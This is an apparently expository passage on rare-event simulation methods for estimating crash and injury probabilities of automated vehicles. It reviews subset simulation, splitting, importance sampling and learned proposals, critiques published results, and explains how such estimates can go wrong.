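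Åsljung adds two practical requirements. The metric should give some warning for every kind of dangerous test, or the search will miss the kinds that score zero until the moment they fail. If one run mixes several types of scenario, their scores must be comparable, or the search will be biased towards one type.

### Splitting a test while it runs

The chains described so far repeat each test from the beginning with slightly different inputs. In splitting, when a run crosses a threshold, the computer copies the state of the simulation and continues each copy with fresh randomness. Beck and Zuev point out that this saves computing time because the copies share the run up to that point, and it needs no Markov chains. The copies also share any inputs fixed at the start, so splitting suits a lead car that keeps changing speed at random but not a cut-in described by three numbers drawn once.

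*Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (Zaker, Blom and colleagues, 2024) used splitting to estimate the risk of a collision between two automated cars. The cars drive in the outer lanes of a three-lane road, and both start moving into the same free space in the middle lane at the same moment. One car notices the other when it comes within a certain zone. After a random delay, most often about 0.6 seconds, the car that noticed calculates the time to collision and returns to its original lane if that is 10 seconds or less. The team chose the settings so that the cars collide if neither notices the other.

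Fixed regions of the road don't work as thresholds when both cars are moving, so the team drew six nested ellipses around each car. The smallest just encloses the car, and the largest is twice that size. A run reaches a level when the ellipses of that size around the two cars touch. Each trial starts with 100 runs, and the computer copies those that reach a level, as evenly as possible, until there are 100 again. It also resamples the time left until the car reacts, because copies that reacted at the same instant would mostly end the same way.

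The team varied the size of the zone in which one car notices the other, and averaged 100 trials for each size:

| Size of the zone, relative to the smallest ellipse | Collisions per million, splitting | Collisions per million, ordinary Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5825 | 191 | 180 |
| 1.6275 | 86 | 79 |
| 1.6725 | 7.6 | 0 |
| 1.7000 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 1.7375 | 0.54 | 0 |

Each splitting result took at most 60,000 partial runs (100 trials, 100 runs, six levels). In the first two rows the methods agree to within 10%. In the others, ordinary Monte Carlo found no collisions, which Zaker and colleagues take as evidence that splitting is more precise. This is hard to judge without knowing the number of ordinary runs. The ordinary Monte Carlo figures in the first two rows are consistent with 180 and 79 collisions in a million runs. If the third row also had a million runs, ordinary Monte Carlo should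 have found about eight collisions, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 2,000. So either the team used fewer ordinary runs for the rarer cases, or the splitting estimate in the third row is too high. Zaker and colleagues don't report the spread of their estimates, which would have helped to decide between these explanations.

Their collision rate also includes some near misses. An ellipse around a rectangular car extends past its bumpers, so two cars in line count as colliding when they are still 1.9 metres apart.

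### Steering towards severe crashes

Gyllenhammar and colleagues wanted to estimate injuries. A search that stops as soon as crashes are common finds mostly mild ones, so they needed a limit-state function that keeps improving after the moment of contact. They used

g = (1 + τ) − (min(BTN, 1) + Δv)

where BTN is the brake threat number calculated after the test, Δv is the closing speed at impact in metres per second (zero if there is no impact), and τ is 26.2 metres per second, the speed at which their injury curve gives a 40% chance of a critical injury. A cut-in that needs 80% of the available braking scores 27.2 − 0.8 = 26.4. A crash at 15 metres per second scores 27.2 − 16 = 11.2. The braking term ranks tests until there is a collision and then stays at 1, after which only the impact speed counts.

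The tests came from their 15-dimensional cut-in model. The system under test was an adaptive cruise control from a Matlab example, altered to brake at up to 10 metres per second squared. The team limited the controller's view to 30 metres because, with the normal range, the car failed so rarely that a reference estimate from ordinary Monte Carlo would have taken billions of tests.

Only about 6% of the ordinary cut-ins produced a brake threat number. If the team had run the usual 10,000 tests and kept 1,000, about 400 of those kept would have been arbitrary picks from tests with no threat. They therefore ran 20,000 tests at the first level and kept the worst 5%, which is also 1,000. At every later level they ran 10,000 tests and kept 10%.

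The first level of the search contained a few collisions. By the fourth, every test was a collision, and by the sixth, every collision was at 15 metres per second or more. At the fourth and sixth levels, the cut-in parameters had distributions close to those of the corresponding collisions in the reference.

Injury estimates need one more change, because a collision at any speed can injure someone. Counting only the last level would leave out the milder collisions, which are far more common. Gyllenhammar and colleagues therefore take the tests at each level that did not advance to the next, average their injury probabilities, and multiply the average by the probability that a test from the traffic model belongs to that group. Adding these products over all levels gives the injury rate, and one run gives the rates for both serious and critical injuries.

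### Estimates that came out too high

The team repeated the whole procedure 36 times, with an average of 96,389 tests per run. The reference used 193 million ordinary tests. All rates are per million cut-ins:

| | Subset simulation, average | Standard deviation between runs | Ordinary Monte Carlo | Ratio of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 21 | 2.5 | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| Critical injury or worse | 2.2 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 4.2 |

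The runs agreed well with each other. Their spreads of 12% and 13% are close to the 10% and 12% that Beck and Zuev's formula gives for events this rare. But their estimates were wrong, and chance can't explain the gap, because the reference is accurate to about 3% for serious injuries and 10% or better for critical ones. With 10,000 tests per level, the bias from setting thresholds and reusing survivors is also far too small to explain it.

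Gyllenhammar and colleagues suggest that the injury curves may be responsible. They question how reliable the curves are near zero and one, and subset simulation samples very fast collisions that never occurred in the reference. None of the 193 million ordinary tests reached a 40% chance of a critical injury.

This explanation doesn't fit the numbers. Both methods used the same curves, so a fault in the curves would move both estimates. The missing fast collisions are also too rare to explain the gap of about 1.7. If none occurred in 193 million tests, their true rate is very probably below 0.016 per million, because a higher rate would produce three or more on average. Even if every one of them caused a critical injury, they would add at most 0.016 to a reference of 0.53.

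The weights better explain part of the gap. The published formula gives level i the weight 0.1ⁱ − 0.1ⁱ⁺¹, which assumes that 10% of the tests pass each threshold, including the first. But only 5% passed the first one. The correct weight for the first group of collisions beyond it is therefore 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, while the formula gives 0.09, and the formula's weights for all later levels are also twice the correct values. The tests that did not pass the first threshold had almost no collisions, so they hardly affect the total.

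If the team's program used the formula as printed, all its injury rates were twice as high as they should have been. Halving them gives 10.5 and 1.1 per million, which are 1.6 and 2.1 times the reference. The collisions at levels four and six closely match those in the reference, which also suggests that the chains found the right kinds of collision and that the error is in the probabilities.

A doubled weight can't explain all of the error, though, because it would raise both injury rates by the same factor, and the critical rate is further off than the serious one. Something else must make the estimate worse at the deeper levels. The team could look for it without running new simulations, by taking the thresholds from a subset simulation run and counting how many of the 193 million ordinary tests pass each one. About 5% should pass the first, 0.5% the second, and so on. The first level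 where the count falls short would be where the error enters.

### What the method saved

The reduction from 193 million tests to 96,389 is about 2,000-fold, which Gyllenhammar and colleagues describe as more than three orders of magnitude. But the reference, which the team made large enough to measure critical injuries reliably, is far more precise for serious injuries than a run of subset simulation.

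Ordinary testing needs about 1/(γ × spread²) tests to estimate the probability γ of an event with a given spread. To match subset simulation's spread of 12% at 6.6 serious injuries per million, it would need about 10.7 million tests, 110 times as many as subset simulation used. This is an upper limit, because results vary less when a test can add a fraction of an injury than when it adds either a whole injury or nothing.

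For critical injuries, the same formula gives 116 million. Since no collision in the reference had a critical-injury probability of 40% or more, the variance is at most 0.4 times what the formula assumes, and the number falls to 47 million. The saving is at most about 480-fold, which is larger than for serious injuries because critical ones are rarer, but still well below 2,000-fold.

These comparisons also don't account for the overestimate. The published subset simulation estimate for serious injuries is 218% too high. Ordinary Monte Carlo with the same number of tests (96,389) would have done better, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of at most 125%. With the weights halved, subset simulation is the more accurate method, with an error of about 60%.

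### Cut-ins that start in the wrong lane

The loophole in the traffic model, which lets the other vehicle start in the tested car's lane, matters more as the search goes on. These starts are rare in ordinary draws from the model but lead to severe collisions, so they pass one threshold after another. By the seventh level of a run that Gyllenhammar and colleagues plotted, the tests had formed three distinct groups of fast collisions, and some of them involved the loophole.

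The reference also allowed these events, so they don't explain the difference between the two methods. Rejecting any first-level draw or chain step that puts the other vehicle in the tested car's lane at the start would remove them from the traffic model. This check uses only the input numbers, so it takes no simulation time.

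## Testing complete driving systems with adaptive and learned sampling

Most of the simulated cars described so far were modeled with a few equations. In a complete driving stack, perception software finds other vehicles in camera, radar or lidar data, planning software chooses a path, and control software steers and brakes. Much of this software may be neural networks, so the tester has no controller equations to work from.

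A stack can also fail in unrelated ways. It might hit the car ahead because low sun blinded its camera, or drift out of its lane because rain hid the markings. Describing traffic that reacts to the tested car takes hundreds of random numbers, whereas a cut-in took three. Each test also takes more computation, because the simulator has to render the camera images.

### Six cars on a simulated highway

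O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, extended the cross-entropy method to complete driving software. They simulated about two kilometres of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, with the tested car driving among five other vehicles. One version of the car drove mainly by lidar, which measures distances with a laser. The other was controlled by a neural network that turned camera images and lidar readings into driving commands.

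To model the other drivers, the team trained neural networks to imitate the traffic in NGSim, a US government set of highway videos. During this training, a second network learns to tell imitated driving from recorded driving, and the first improves by becoming harder to detect. The team trained several imitators and fitted a normal distribution to the 404 weights in the final layer, so that every draw gives a slightly different driver. With the starting position, heading and speed of each car, a test has more than 400 random numbers. (The paper's own figure is about 500.)

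Only the driver models come from data; the team assumed the distributions of starting positions and speeds. They also appear to draw one set of weights for all five surrounding cars, because five separate sets would contain over 2,000 numbers. An aggressive draw would then make all five drivers aggressive at once, which probably happens less often in real traffic.

In the cross-entropy search for cut-ins, a round with no failures was useless. O'Kelly and colleagues avoid this problem by approaching failure in stages, as subset simulation does. Each round fits the proposal to the most dangerous 1% of its tests, whether or not they failed, until that 1% consists of failures. In tests drawn from the final proposal, other cars boxed in the tested car, and the cars behind it drove about 20% faster.

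The search could change the traffic only slightly, because likelihood ratios become numerically unstable with hundreds of numbers. The team let the average of each network weight move by at most 0.01 and kept its spread fixed. This also kept the drivers' behavior reasonably humanlike, but it limits how common failures can become.

Their measure of danger is the shortest time to collision in a run, measured from the centre of the tested car, and the run ends on impact. Suppose the front bumper is 2.4 metres ahead of the centre. If the car rear-ends another at a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the time to collision never falls below 0.24 seconds, so with a threshold of 0.14 seconds this crash would not count as a failure. The time can fall much lower in a sideswipe because the side of the car is closer to its centre. The probabilities are therefore not crash rates, since they can leave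 out some crashes.

These are the results for the lidar version, in failures per 100,000 tests, with one standard error:

| Threshold | Ordinary Monte Carlo, 1.3 million tests | Importance sampling, 100,000 tests | Ordinary Monte Carlo, 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 1.24 ± 0.31 | 1.98 ± 0.89 | 2.0 ± 1.4 |
| 0.15 s | 8.1 ± 0.8 | 6.6 ± 1.5 | 10.0 ± 3.2 |
| 0.19 s | 133 ± 3 | 108 ± 10 | 132 ± 12 |
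| 0.20 s | 186 ± 4 | 164 ± 14 | 185 ± 14 |

The study's headline speed-up of 2 to 20 times over ordinary Monte Carlo measures how many more dangerous events the proposal produces. The number of tests needed depends on the variance, which fell by a factor of 2 to 16 across the settings and thresholds. In the table, the variance fell by a factor of about 2.5 at a threshold of 0.14 seconds and 4.4 at 0.15 seconds, but did not fall at 0.20 seconds.

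The comparison also leaves out the 500,000 tests used in the search, which ran 100 rounds of 5,000. With those extra tests, ordinary Monte Carlo would have had one-sixth of the variance in the last column, less than importance sampling had in every row.

The camera version was a better case for the method. Its simulations ran about 15 times slower, so the team searched with only 20,000 tests before drawing the final 50,000. At the three strictest thresholds, the variance was 4 to 8 times smaller than with 50,000 ordinary tests, which more than makes up for the tests used in the search. However, all four estimates were lower than the ordinary ones. The largest gap was 19 failures per 100,000 tests compared with 43, or 2.5 standard errors. Chance could explain that gap, but so could a proposal that misses some kinds of failure, and the team had no larger reference run for this car.

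The method returns a failure probability. The tester must supply a traffic model, a simulator that can change the other drivers for every run, and a score for how dangerous each run was. The tester needs no knowledge of the driving software.

### OpenPilot as a black box

In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) applied the same framework to OpenPilot, Comma AI's highway driver-assistance system, which was in more than 4,500 cars at the time. The test again involved six vehicles, now on a one-kilometre highway in the simulator CARLA, with varying weather and runs of at most ten seconds. The search algorithm chose the inputs and received only the shortest time to collision.

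They replaced the cross-entropy method with adaptive multilevel splitting, which here works almost exactly like subset simulation. They then trained a normalizing flow on the failures that splitting found and used it as the proposal for importance sampling. A flow suits this job because it can generate new tests and compute the exact density of each one, which the likelihood ratio requires.

Splitting alone beat ordinary Monte Carlo only for events rarer than about one in 1,000, and cut the variance by a factor of up to ten. Adding the flow cut it by a factor of about 100. This comparison is fairer than the earlier one because ordinary Monte Carlo used as many tests as splitting and the flow combined. But the flow learns only from failures that splitting found, so it is unlikely to make up for a kind of failure that splitting missed.

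OpenPilot failed in about one of every 10,000 runs, where failure means a time to collision below 0.1 seconds. At about 20 metres per second, a ten-second run covers 200 metres, so this is about one failure every 1,250 miles. The reference for the splitting estimates was 160,000 ordinary runs. At this rate they would contain about 16 failures, so the failure rate estimated from them is uncertain by about 25%.

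Cars with OpenPilot had already driven over 10 million miles, so the estimated rate of one failure every 1,250 miles would have meant more than 8,000 failures. Norden and colleagues mention a lack of publicly discussed incidents. But the estimate counts some near misses as failures, drivers supervise OpenPilot and can brake, and most of the cars also had radar, which CARLA could not simulate. The estimate therefore describes an unsupervised, camera-only OpenPilot in the simulator's mix of weather.

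The failures fell into four groups, divided by weather (direct sun or rain) and by whether the vehicles had similar or very different speeds. Rain failures were about twice as likely as sun failures under the traffic model. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera, and the vision software correctly registered high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planner made little use of that uncertainty, and because the average estimate of the car's position had shifted forward, OpenPilot accelerated into the car. Neither program failed badly on its own, so testing each separately would not have found the problem.

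This method also returns a failure probability and ranks failures by likelihood. It needs a traffic model, a danger score, and a driving stack that runs in simulation. Getting OpenPilot to run in simulation was a large part of the work, because its programs run in parallel against a real clock and the team had to rewrite them to run in a fixed order on the simulator's clock.

### Changing traffic only at critical moments

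A University of Michigan group handled the large number of random inputs differently. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021), the surrounding vehicles drive naturally nearly all the time, and one of them occasionally makes a dangerous move.

The natural behaviour comes from the Ann Arbor recordings and the Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems trial, limited to highway driving in dry daylight. Each simulated vehicle has 33 possible manoeuvres: a lane change to either side, or one of 31 accelerations between −4 and 2 metres per second squared. The team counted how often real drivers chose each manoeuvre in a given situation, and every simulated vehicle draws a manoeuvre from these frequencies once a second.

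Over a 400-metre test, the vehicles near the tested car make about 95 manoeuvres. If a proposal altered all of them, the weight of the test would be a product of 95 ratios, with the instability described for car-following. But most crashes depend on what one or two vehicles do in a short time. The team proved that a tester can use importance sampling for those few critical choices and ordinary sampling for all the others, and keep the advantages of both. At each step, the simulation works as follows:

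1. For every nearby vehicle and manoeuvre, multiply the natural probability of the manoeuvre by the probability that it leads to a crash. The product is the criticality.
2. Select the vehicle with the highest total criticality. If every total is zero, all vehicles drive naturally.
3. With probability ε, draw the selected vehicle's manoeuvre from its natural frequencies. Otherwise, draw it in proportion to criticality.
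4. Multiply the weight of the test by the manoeuvre's natural probability divided by its probability under step 3.

Suppose a car in the next lane has a 1 in 10,000 chance of cutting in during this second, and nothing else it could do is dangerous. With ε = 0.5, the car cuts in about half the time. Cutting in multiplies the weight by about 0.0002, and any other action doubles it. A single step can never raise the weight by more than a factor of 1/ε.

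The crash probabilities in step 1 come from a substitute for the tested car, as in the car-following study that Feng and colleagues published in 2019. Crashes that the substitute fails to predict are no more common than in ordinary testing. If such crashes occur in one of every million ordinary tests, a run of 50,000 tests will probably contain none, and the estimate will leave them out.

The team tested two cars on a simulated highway until the relative half-width fell to 30%:

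| Tested car | Miles per crash | Ordinary tests | Tests with altered traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based driver model | 513,000 | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 times |
| Driver trained by reinforcement learning | 1.54 million | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 times |

They altered only 1.5 to 1.7% of the manoeuvres near the tested car, or between one and two per test. For the second car, 4.6% of the tests ended in a crash. After weighting, the rates of five types of crash matched those from ordinary testing within the target precision. The exact reduction is less certain, because in ten repetitions at each of three values of ε, the second car needed between 2,270 and 9,400 tests on average, fewer than in the main run.

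Feng and colleagues conclude that the first car is about as safe as American drivers, who crash on highways about once every 479,000 miles. The two aren't directly comparable, though, because the human figure includes rain, darkness and drivers braking harder than 4 metres per second squared, and the simulation includes none of these.

The method gives a crash rate, broken down by type of crash. It requires a lot of recorded driving, a reasonable substitute for the tested car, and control over every surrounding vehicle throughout the test.

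### Learning when to intervene

The 2021 method calculates criticality from the substitute and a few simplified encounters. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a neural network learns which dangerous move a surrounding vehicle should make, when, and with what probability. Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this because crashes are so rare that almost none of the training data contain information about them.

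Dense reinforcement learning discards every time step at which a crash is not possible soon and treats the remaining steps as consecutive. In 400-metre tests on a two-lane highway, this removed 95.7% of the runs entirely and 99.78% of all time steps. The method still needs a measure of criticality to decide which steps to keep.

The network gets no reward for a run without a crash. For a crash, the reward is

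−(weight under the network's proposal) × (weight under the proposal that generated the run)

When the second proposal generates the runs, this reward averages −E[I·L²], where the expectation is taken under the network's own proposal. E[I·L²] determines how many tests importance sampling needs, so the network learns to reduce that number directly.

The proposal that generates the training runs has to stay fixed. When the network trained on runs from its own changing proposal, crashes became much more common in training, but the crash rates estimated from the resulting traffic were too low.

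With the fixed proposal, the numbers of tests needed for a relative half-width of 30% were:

| Test | Ordinary tests | Learned traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m, two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| 25 km, three-lane highway | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.91 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |

The 25-kilometre result is the most impressive, because a trip of that length contains thousands of manoeuvres.

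To check accuracy, the team ran 234 million ordinary tests of the two-lane case. At the measured rate of 1.58 crashes per ten million tests, these would produce about 37 crashes. That is enough to confirm the overall crash rate to within roughly 16%, but it only weakly confirms the separate rates for sideswipe, rear-end, angle and head-on crashes.

Feng and colleagues also tested the complete open-source driving system Autoware on a real Lincoln sedan at two test tracks in Michigan. The car's computer received simulated traffic as if it were real, so crashes with it caused no damage. The estimates reached the target precision after 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban one. The researchers estimated that ordinary testing would need 25 million and 21 million tests, respectively, more than 100,000 times as many.

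Ordinary track testing would take too many runs to carry out, so there is no ordinary result to compare with. The agreement in simulation supports the method, but those simulations used simpler cars. With so few track tests, a kind of failure that the learned traffic causes less than once in several hundred runs would probably not appear.

### Learning the shape of the failure region

Deep importance sampling trains a neural network to predict whether the tested system will pass or fail a test. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* trains this network on a set of tests that already includes failures. Each unit in the network outputs either zero or a linear function of its inputs, so the predicted failure region has flat sides. This lets optimisation software find the most likely point in the region.

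The program then cuts away the part of the region that this point covers and looks for the likeliest point in what remains, repeating until nothing is left. The result is an estimate of all the region's dominating points. The proposal is a mixture of normal distributions, one centred on each point. The final tests run on the real system, and each failure gets its usual weight, so the classifier influences only where the tests go. (Two variants count the classifier's predicted failures instead, to get an upper bound on the failure rate.)

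Deep importance sampling brought only a modest gain in the one driving example, in which one car cuts in front of the tested car while another follows close behind. It needed 178,832 tests to reach a relative error of 20%, while ordinary Monte Carlo needed 431,210, or 2.4 times as many.

The second example was a traffic-sign classifier, tested by adding random noise to every pixel of its images. The reduction was 43-fold, and the team calculated that it would exceed 600-fold for rarer errors. They had to stop the search for dominating points after 72 hours, when they had found 100 and far more remained.

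The sign estimate was within 2% of the reference, but this is weak evidence that the method is accurate. The errors occur about twice per million images, so if the reference used a million images, as in the team's general description, it would contain only about two errors. Independent pixel noise is also a poor model of how rain, dirt or glare affects a camera image. The method does return a failure probability, but it needs a formula for the natural distribution of the inputs and an initial set of failures to learn from. For a very reliable system, finding those first failures is itself a rare-event problem.

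Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, avoid this requirement by combining subset simulation with adaptive importance sampling. Their method updates several proposals at each threshold, which makes it less likely that all of them settle on one kind of failure, and reuses all earlier tests in the final estimate. It returns a probability and needs only the input distribution and a limit-state function. They tested it on general reliability problems, so its performance on driving software is still an open question.

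### Diffusion models that generate failures

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually turns data into random noise, so it can turn new noise into examples that resemble the data. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025), the data are sequences of sensor errors that cause a car to crash at a simulated four-way intersection.

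The tested car follows a simple driving rule and sees one other vehicle through a noisy sensor. The sensor's errors in position and speed at 23 moments make up 92 random numbers. Training starts with ordinary random errors. In each round, the team simulates a batch of error sequences, keeps those that bring the cars closest together, retrains the model on them, and uses it to generate sequences meant to bring the cars closer still.

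To see whether the generated failures resembled the true ones, Wang and colleagues spent three weeks running ordinary simulations on a computer cluster. They also compared the model with a cross-entropy proposal made of a single normal distribution:

| Where the other vehicle comes from | Ordinary tests | Failures found | Crash share, diffusion | Crash share, cross-entropy | Coverage, diffusion | Coverage, cross-entropy |
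|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 707 million | 1,028 | 21.3% | 0% | 0.80 | none |
| North | 2.5 million | 1,892 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| West | 50 million | 1,083 | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 11 million | 1,017 | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.78 | 0.38 |

Coverage is roughly the share of true failures that have a generated failure close by. Wherever both methods found crashes, the diffusion model had about twice the coverage of the cross-entropy proposal, but it missed more than half of the true failures when the other vehicle came from the west. When that vehicle came from the north, cross-entropy produced crashes more often but of fewer kinds, so a tester who looked only at the share of crashes would have picked the wrong method.

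The model generates examples of failures but does not estimate the probability of failure. It produces each sample through many random steps, which makes the sample's density hard to compute, and the likelihood ratio requires that density. The model needs a distribution of sensor errors and a measure of how close each run came to a crash, but it does not need recorded crashes or knowledge of the driving software. The experiments used sensor noise high enough to produce a workable number of failures, so the crash rates in the reference runs do not estimate crash rates with real sensors.

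### A commercial trucking system

In the July 2026 study *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, researchers from Stanford and the trucking company Torc Robotics tried two such searches on commercial driving software. They simulated a highway cut-in and added errors to the truck's perceived position of the nearest vehicle. The errors along the road had a standard deviation of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance, or 2 metres for a vehicle 50 metres away.

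The first search, adaptive stress testing, uses reinforcement learning to choose the error at every step. The reward is higher for likely errors, and a run without a collision is penalized more the farther the vehicles were from colliding. The second, diffusion-based failure sampling, starts from 500 ordinary runs and trains a diffusion model in stages, much as Wang and colleagues did.

| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Test runs with a collision | Time for the test runs |
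|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Monte Carlo | none | 2,000 | 0 | 26 hours |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% | 5.5 hours |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 1,000 | 300 | 9 (3%) | 3.9 hours |

A widely used textbook driver model crashed in 40.1% of ordinary runs, while the commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000 runs. The planner is clearly much better, but its true failure probability in this scenario could be as high as one in 670, at 95% confidence.

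Adaptive stress testing's collisions are much less realistic than the diffusion method's, although its results in the table look far better. The natural logarithm of the probability density of its error sequences averaged −2,870, compared with −1,491 for the diffusion method. That difference corresponds to a factor of about e^1,380 in density, so the collisions it found would add practically nothing to a real failure rate. The diffusion method's collisions were about as likely as ordinary error sequences.

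The nine collisions from the diffusion method are also more useful to an engineer. In four of them, the truck eventually had to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared to avoid the collision, which it could not do. The researchers attribute the other five to the planner. Ten more runs were near misses, with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds.

Adaptive stress testing also tended to find the same failure repeatedly. The researchers grouped 300 of its collisions into three typical patterns of error, and each pattern caused collisions again when they fed it back into the simulation. They then ran the trained search, without retraining, on two variants with the cut-in distance 5 metres longer or shorter, and all 200 runs ended in a collision. The published counts cover only this cut-in and its two variants.

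Neither search returns a failure probability. Both need a distribution of sensor errors as input, which the researchers assumed rather than measured. They treat this distribution as a safety requirement and argue that a truck whose sensors have smaller errors should be at least as safe as the simulated one.

That argument holds only if real sensor errors, like the simulated ones, are independent from one step to the next. Independent errors mostly cancel out, but a real sensor can be wrong in the same direction for several seconds. The collisions in this study required a leftward bias, so a sensor with smaller but persistent errors could be more dangerous than the simulated one.

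## How to tell when an estimate is wrong

Even if the traffic model is exactly right, an estimated failure probability can be badly wrong. The tests may have missed a whole kind of failure, a few weights may dominate the total, the chains in subset simulation may have stopped exploring, or the tester may have counted the wrong event. These errors often don't show up in the confidence interval.

### A missed failure region

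Suppose a car's sideways drift X follows a standard normal distribution. The test fails if X is above 3.5, because of a barrier on the right, or below −3, because of a slightly closer barrier on the left. These two failures have probabilities 0.00023 and 0.00135, so the true failure probability is 0.00158.

A tester who knows only about the right-hand barrier centres the proposal on 3.5 and keeps the spread at 1. The likelihood ratio is then

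L(x) = e^(6.125 − 3.5x)

The 10,000 tests, half of which fail, give an estimated failure probability of 0.00023 with a 95% interval of about ±4%, but the true probability is nearly seven times higher.

Importance sampling is still unbiased here because the proposal can produce a drift below −3. It does so only once in 25 billion tests, however, and a single test at −3 would carry a weight of about 17 million. About one run in 2.5 million would contain such a test, and that run would give an impossible probability estimate above 1,600. These rare runs raise the average over all runs to 0.00158, while practically every run gives 0.00023.

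The confidence interval doesn't reveal the error because its width is calculated from the weights of the failures in the run. In all of those failures the car hit the right-hand barrier, and their weights are all small. The interval therefore correctly describes how precisely the run measured right-hand failures, but it doesn't account for the failures the run missed. More tests narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

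Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove that this happens generally with two boundaries and a proposal centred on one of them. In their experiments on a problem with two variables, a cross-entropy proposal made of a single normal distribution gave about half the true probability, usually with a reported relative error below 5%. A mixture of two normals came close to the truth. In a problem with five variables, where a test failed if it landed far enough from the centre in any direction, even mixtures of 25, 50 or 75 normals gave estimates that were too low, though the gap shrank as the number of normals grew.

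The remedy is a proposal that covers both sides, but the ways of doing this differ greatly in cost:

| Where the tests come from | Tests needed for the usual precision | Typical estimate from 10,000 tests | Reported 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic model (ordinary Monte Carlo) | 26,000 | 0.0016 | 49% |
| Normal centred on 3.5 | 2.4 trillion | 0.00023 | 4% |
| 90% from that normal, 10% from the traffic model | 221,000 | 0.0002, 0.0012 or 0.0022 | 4% for the lowest, over 100% for the others |
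| Half centred on 3.5, half on −3 | 230 | 0.0016 | 5% |

The third row uses a defensive mixture, which *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* uses to keep weights bounded. If a tenth of the tests come from the traffic model, no weight can exceed 10. The 10,000 tests then contain 1.35 left-hand failures on average, and each adds 0.001 to the estimate. Even one is hard to overlook, but 26% of runs contain none and look just like the second row. A defensive mixture can therefore reveal that an estimate is wrong, but only when ordinary testing could nearly find the missed failures.

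The run contains no sign of the error, so the tester needs evidence from outside it. Zuev notes that engineers often use ordinary Monte Carlo to check other methods. Here 10,000 ordinary tests would produce about 16 failures, compared with the two expected from the biased estimate. This check takes too many tests for crashes at one in ten million, but the tester can apply it to a milder event, such as a near miss.

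Testers can also check an estimate without running more simulations. They collect failures from any source, such as fault reports, track tests or a falsification search, and compute each failure's likelihood ratio under the proposal. A ratio of 17 million shows that the proposal almost never samples that kind of failure.

Comparing estimates from different methods can also reveal an error. In a car-following problem with 15 random inputs, Arief and colleagues had no reference value because ordinary Monte Carlo produced no crashes. A single-normal proposal and subset simulation both gave steady estimates, but two other methods gave higher ones. They concluded that the two lower estimates were wrong, since missing a failure region almost always makes an estimate too low.

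### Unstable weights

A proposal can cover every failure and still give an unreliable total if a few tests carry most of the weight. The usual measure is the effective sample size, calculated from the weights of the failing tests:

ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If all the weights are equal, ESS equals the number of failures. The three crashes in the earlier cross-entropy example, with weights of 0.00112, 0.00075 and 0.00007, have an ESS of 2.1, and the largest weight makes up 58% of the total.

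The relative half-width is very nearly z/√ESS when only a small share of the tests fail, and slightly smaller otherwise. Just as ordinary testing needs about 41 failures, importance sampling therefore needs an ESS of about 41. In the simplified cut-in, the overly dangerous proposal with a mean of 100 produced about 2,000 crashes in 2,240 tests, but their ESS was only 40.

In the two-barrier example, the 10,000 tests with the proposal centred on 3.5 have an ESS of about 2,000, which looks excellent. If a run with the defensive mixture contains one left-hand failure, that test holds 81% of the failures' total weight and the ESS drops to 1.5. A high ESS shows only that the failures in the run have similar weights, although a low ESS is a reliable sign of trouble.

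Weights often become unstable because the proposal's tail is too thin. Suppose a tester uses a normal proposal with mean 10.5 and standard deviation 0.5 for the simplified cut-in, where crashes begin at X = 10. The proposal produces crashes in 84% of tests, but its tail falls far faster than the exponential tail of the traffic model, so the weights grow without limit as X increases and their variance is infinite. A typical run of 1,000 tests gives an estimate about 12% too low, with a calculated 95% half-width of about 6%. About one run in 30 contains a test above 12.5, which alone raises the estimate by 30% or more of the true value.

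In such a run, the problem appears as a sudden jump in a graph of the estimate against the number of tests. The graphs of the other runs look smooth, so the tester should also compare the formulas for the two tails. Here the exponential proposal with a mean of 11 fixes the problem.

### Intervals that are too narrow

Even when nothing is missing, a 95% interval may contain the true value less than 95% of the time. Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, measured this for ordinary Monte Carlo with a failure probability of one in a million. With enough tests to expect five failures, the textbook interval contained the true value only about 87% of the time. This rose to about 93% with enough tests to expect ten or thirty failures.

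The exact interval, which is calculated directly from the binomial distribution, is recommended whenever the stated confidence must be guaranteed. For a run with five failures, the textbook formula gives a range of 0.6 to 9.4 expected failures, while the exact interval is 1.6 to 11.7. The textbook range is too low at both ends, which is unsafe because it understates how often failures could occur. Wilson's interval, a corrected version of the textbook formula, performs well in practice but doesn't guarantee the stated confidence.

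The textbook interval does much better if the tester continues until a fixed number of failures has occurred. Its coverage was then 95 to 96%, even with only five failures. In ordinary testing, the usual stopping rule is nearly the same as this, because the relative half-width depends almost entirely on the number of failures.

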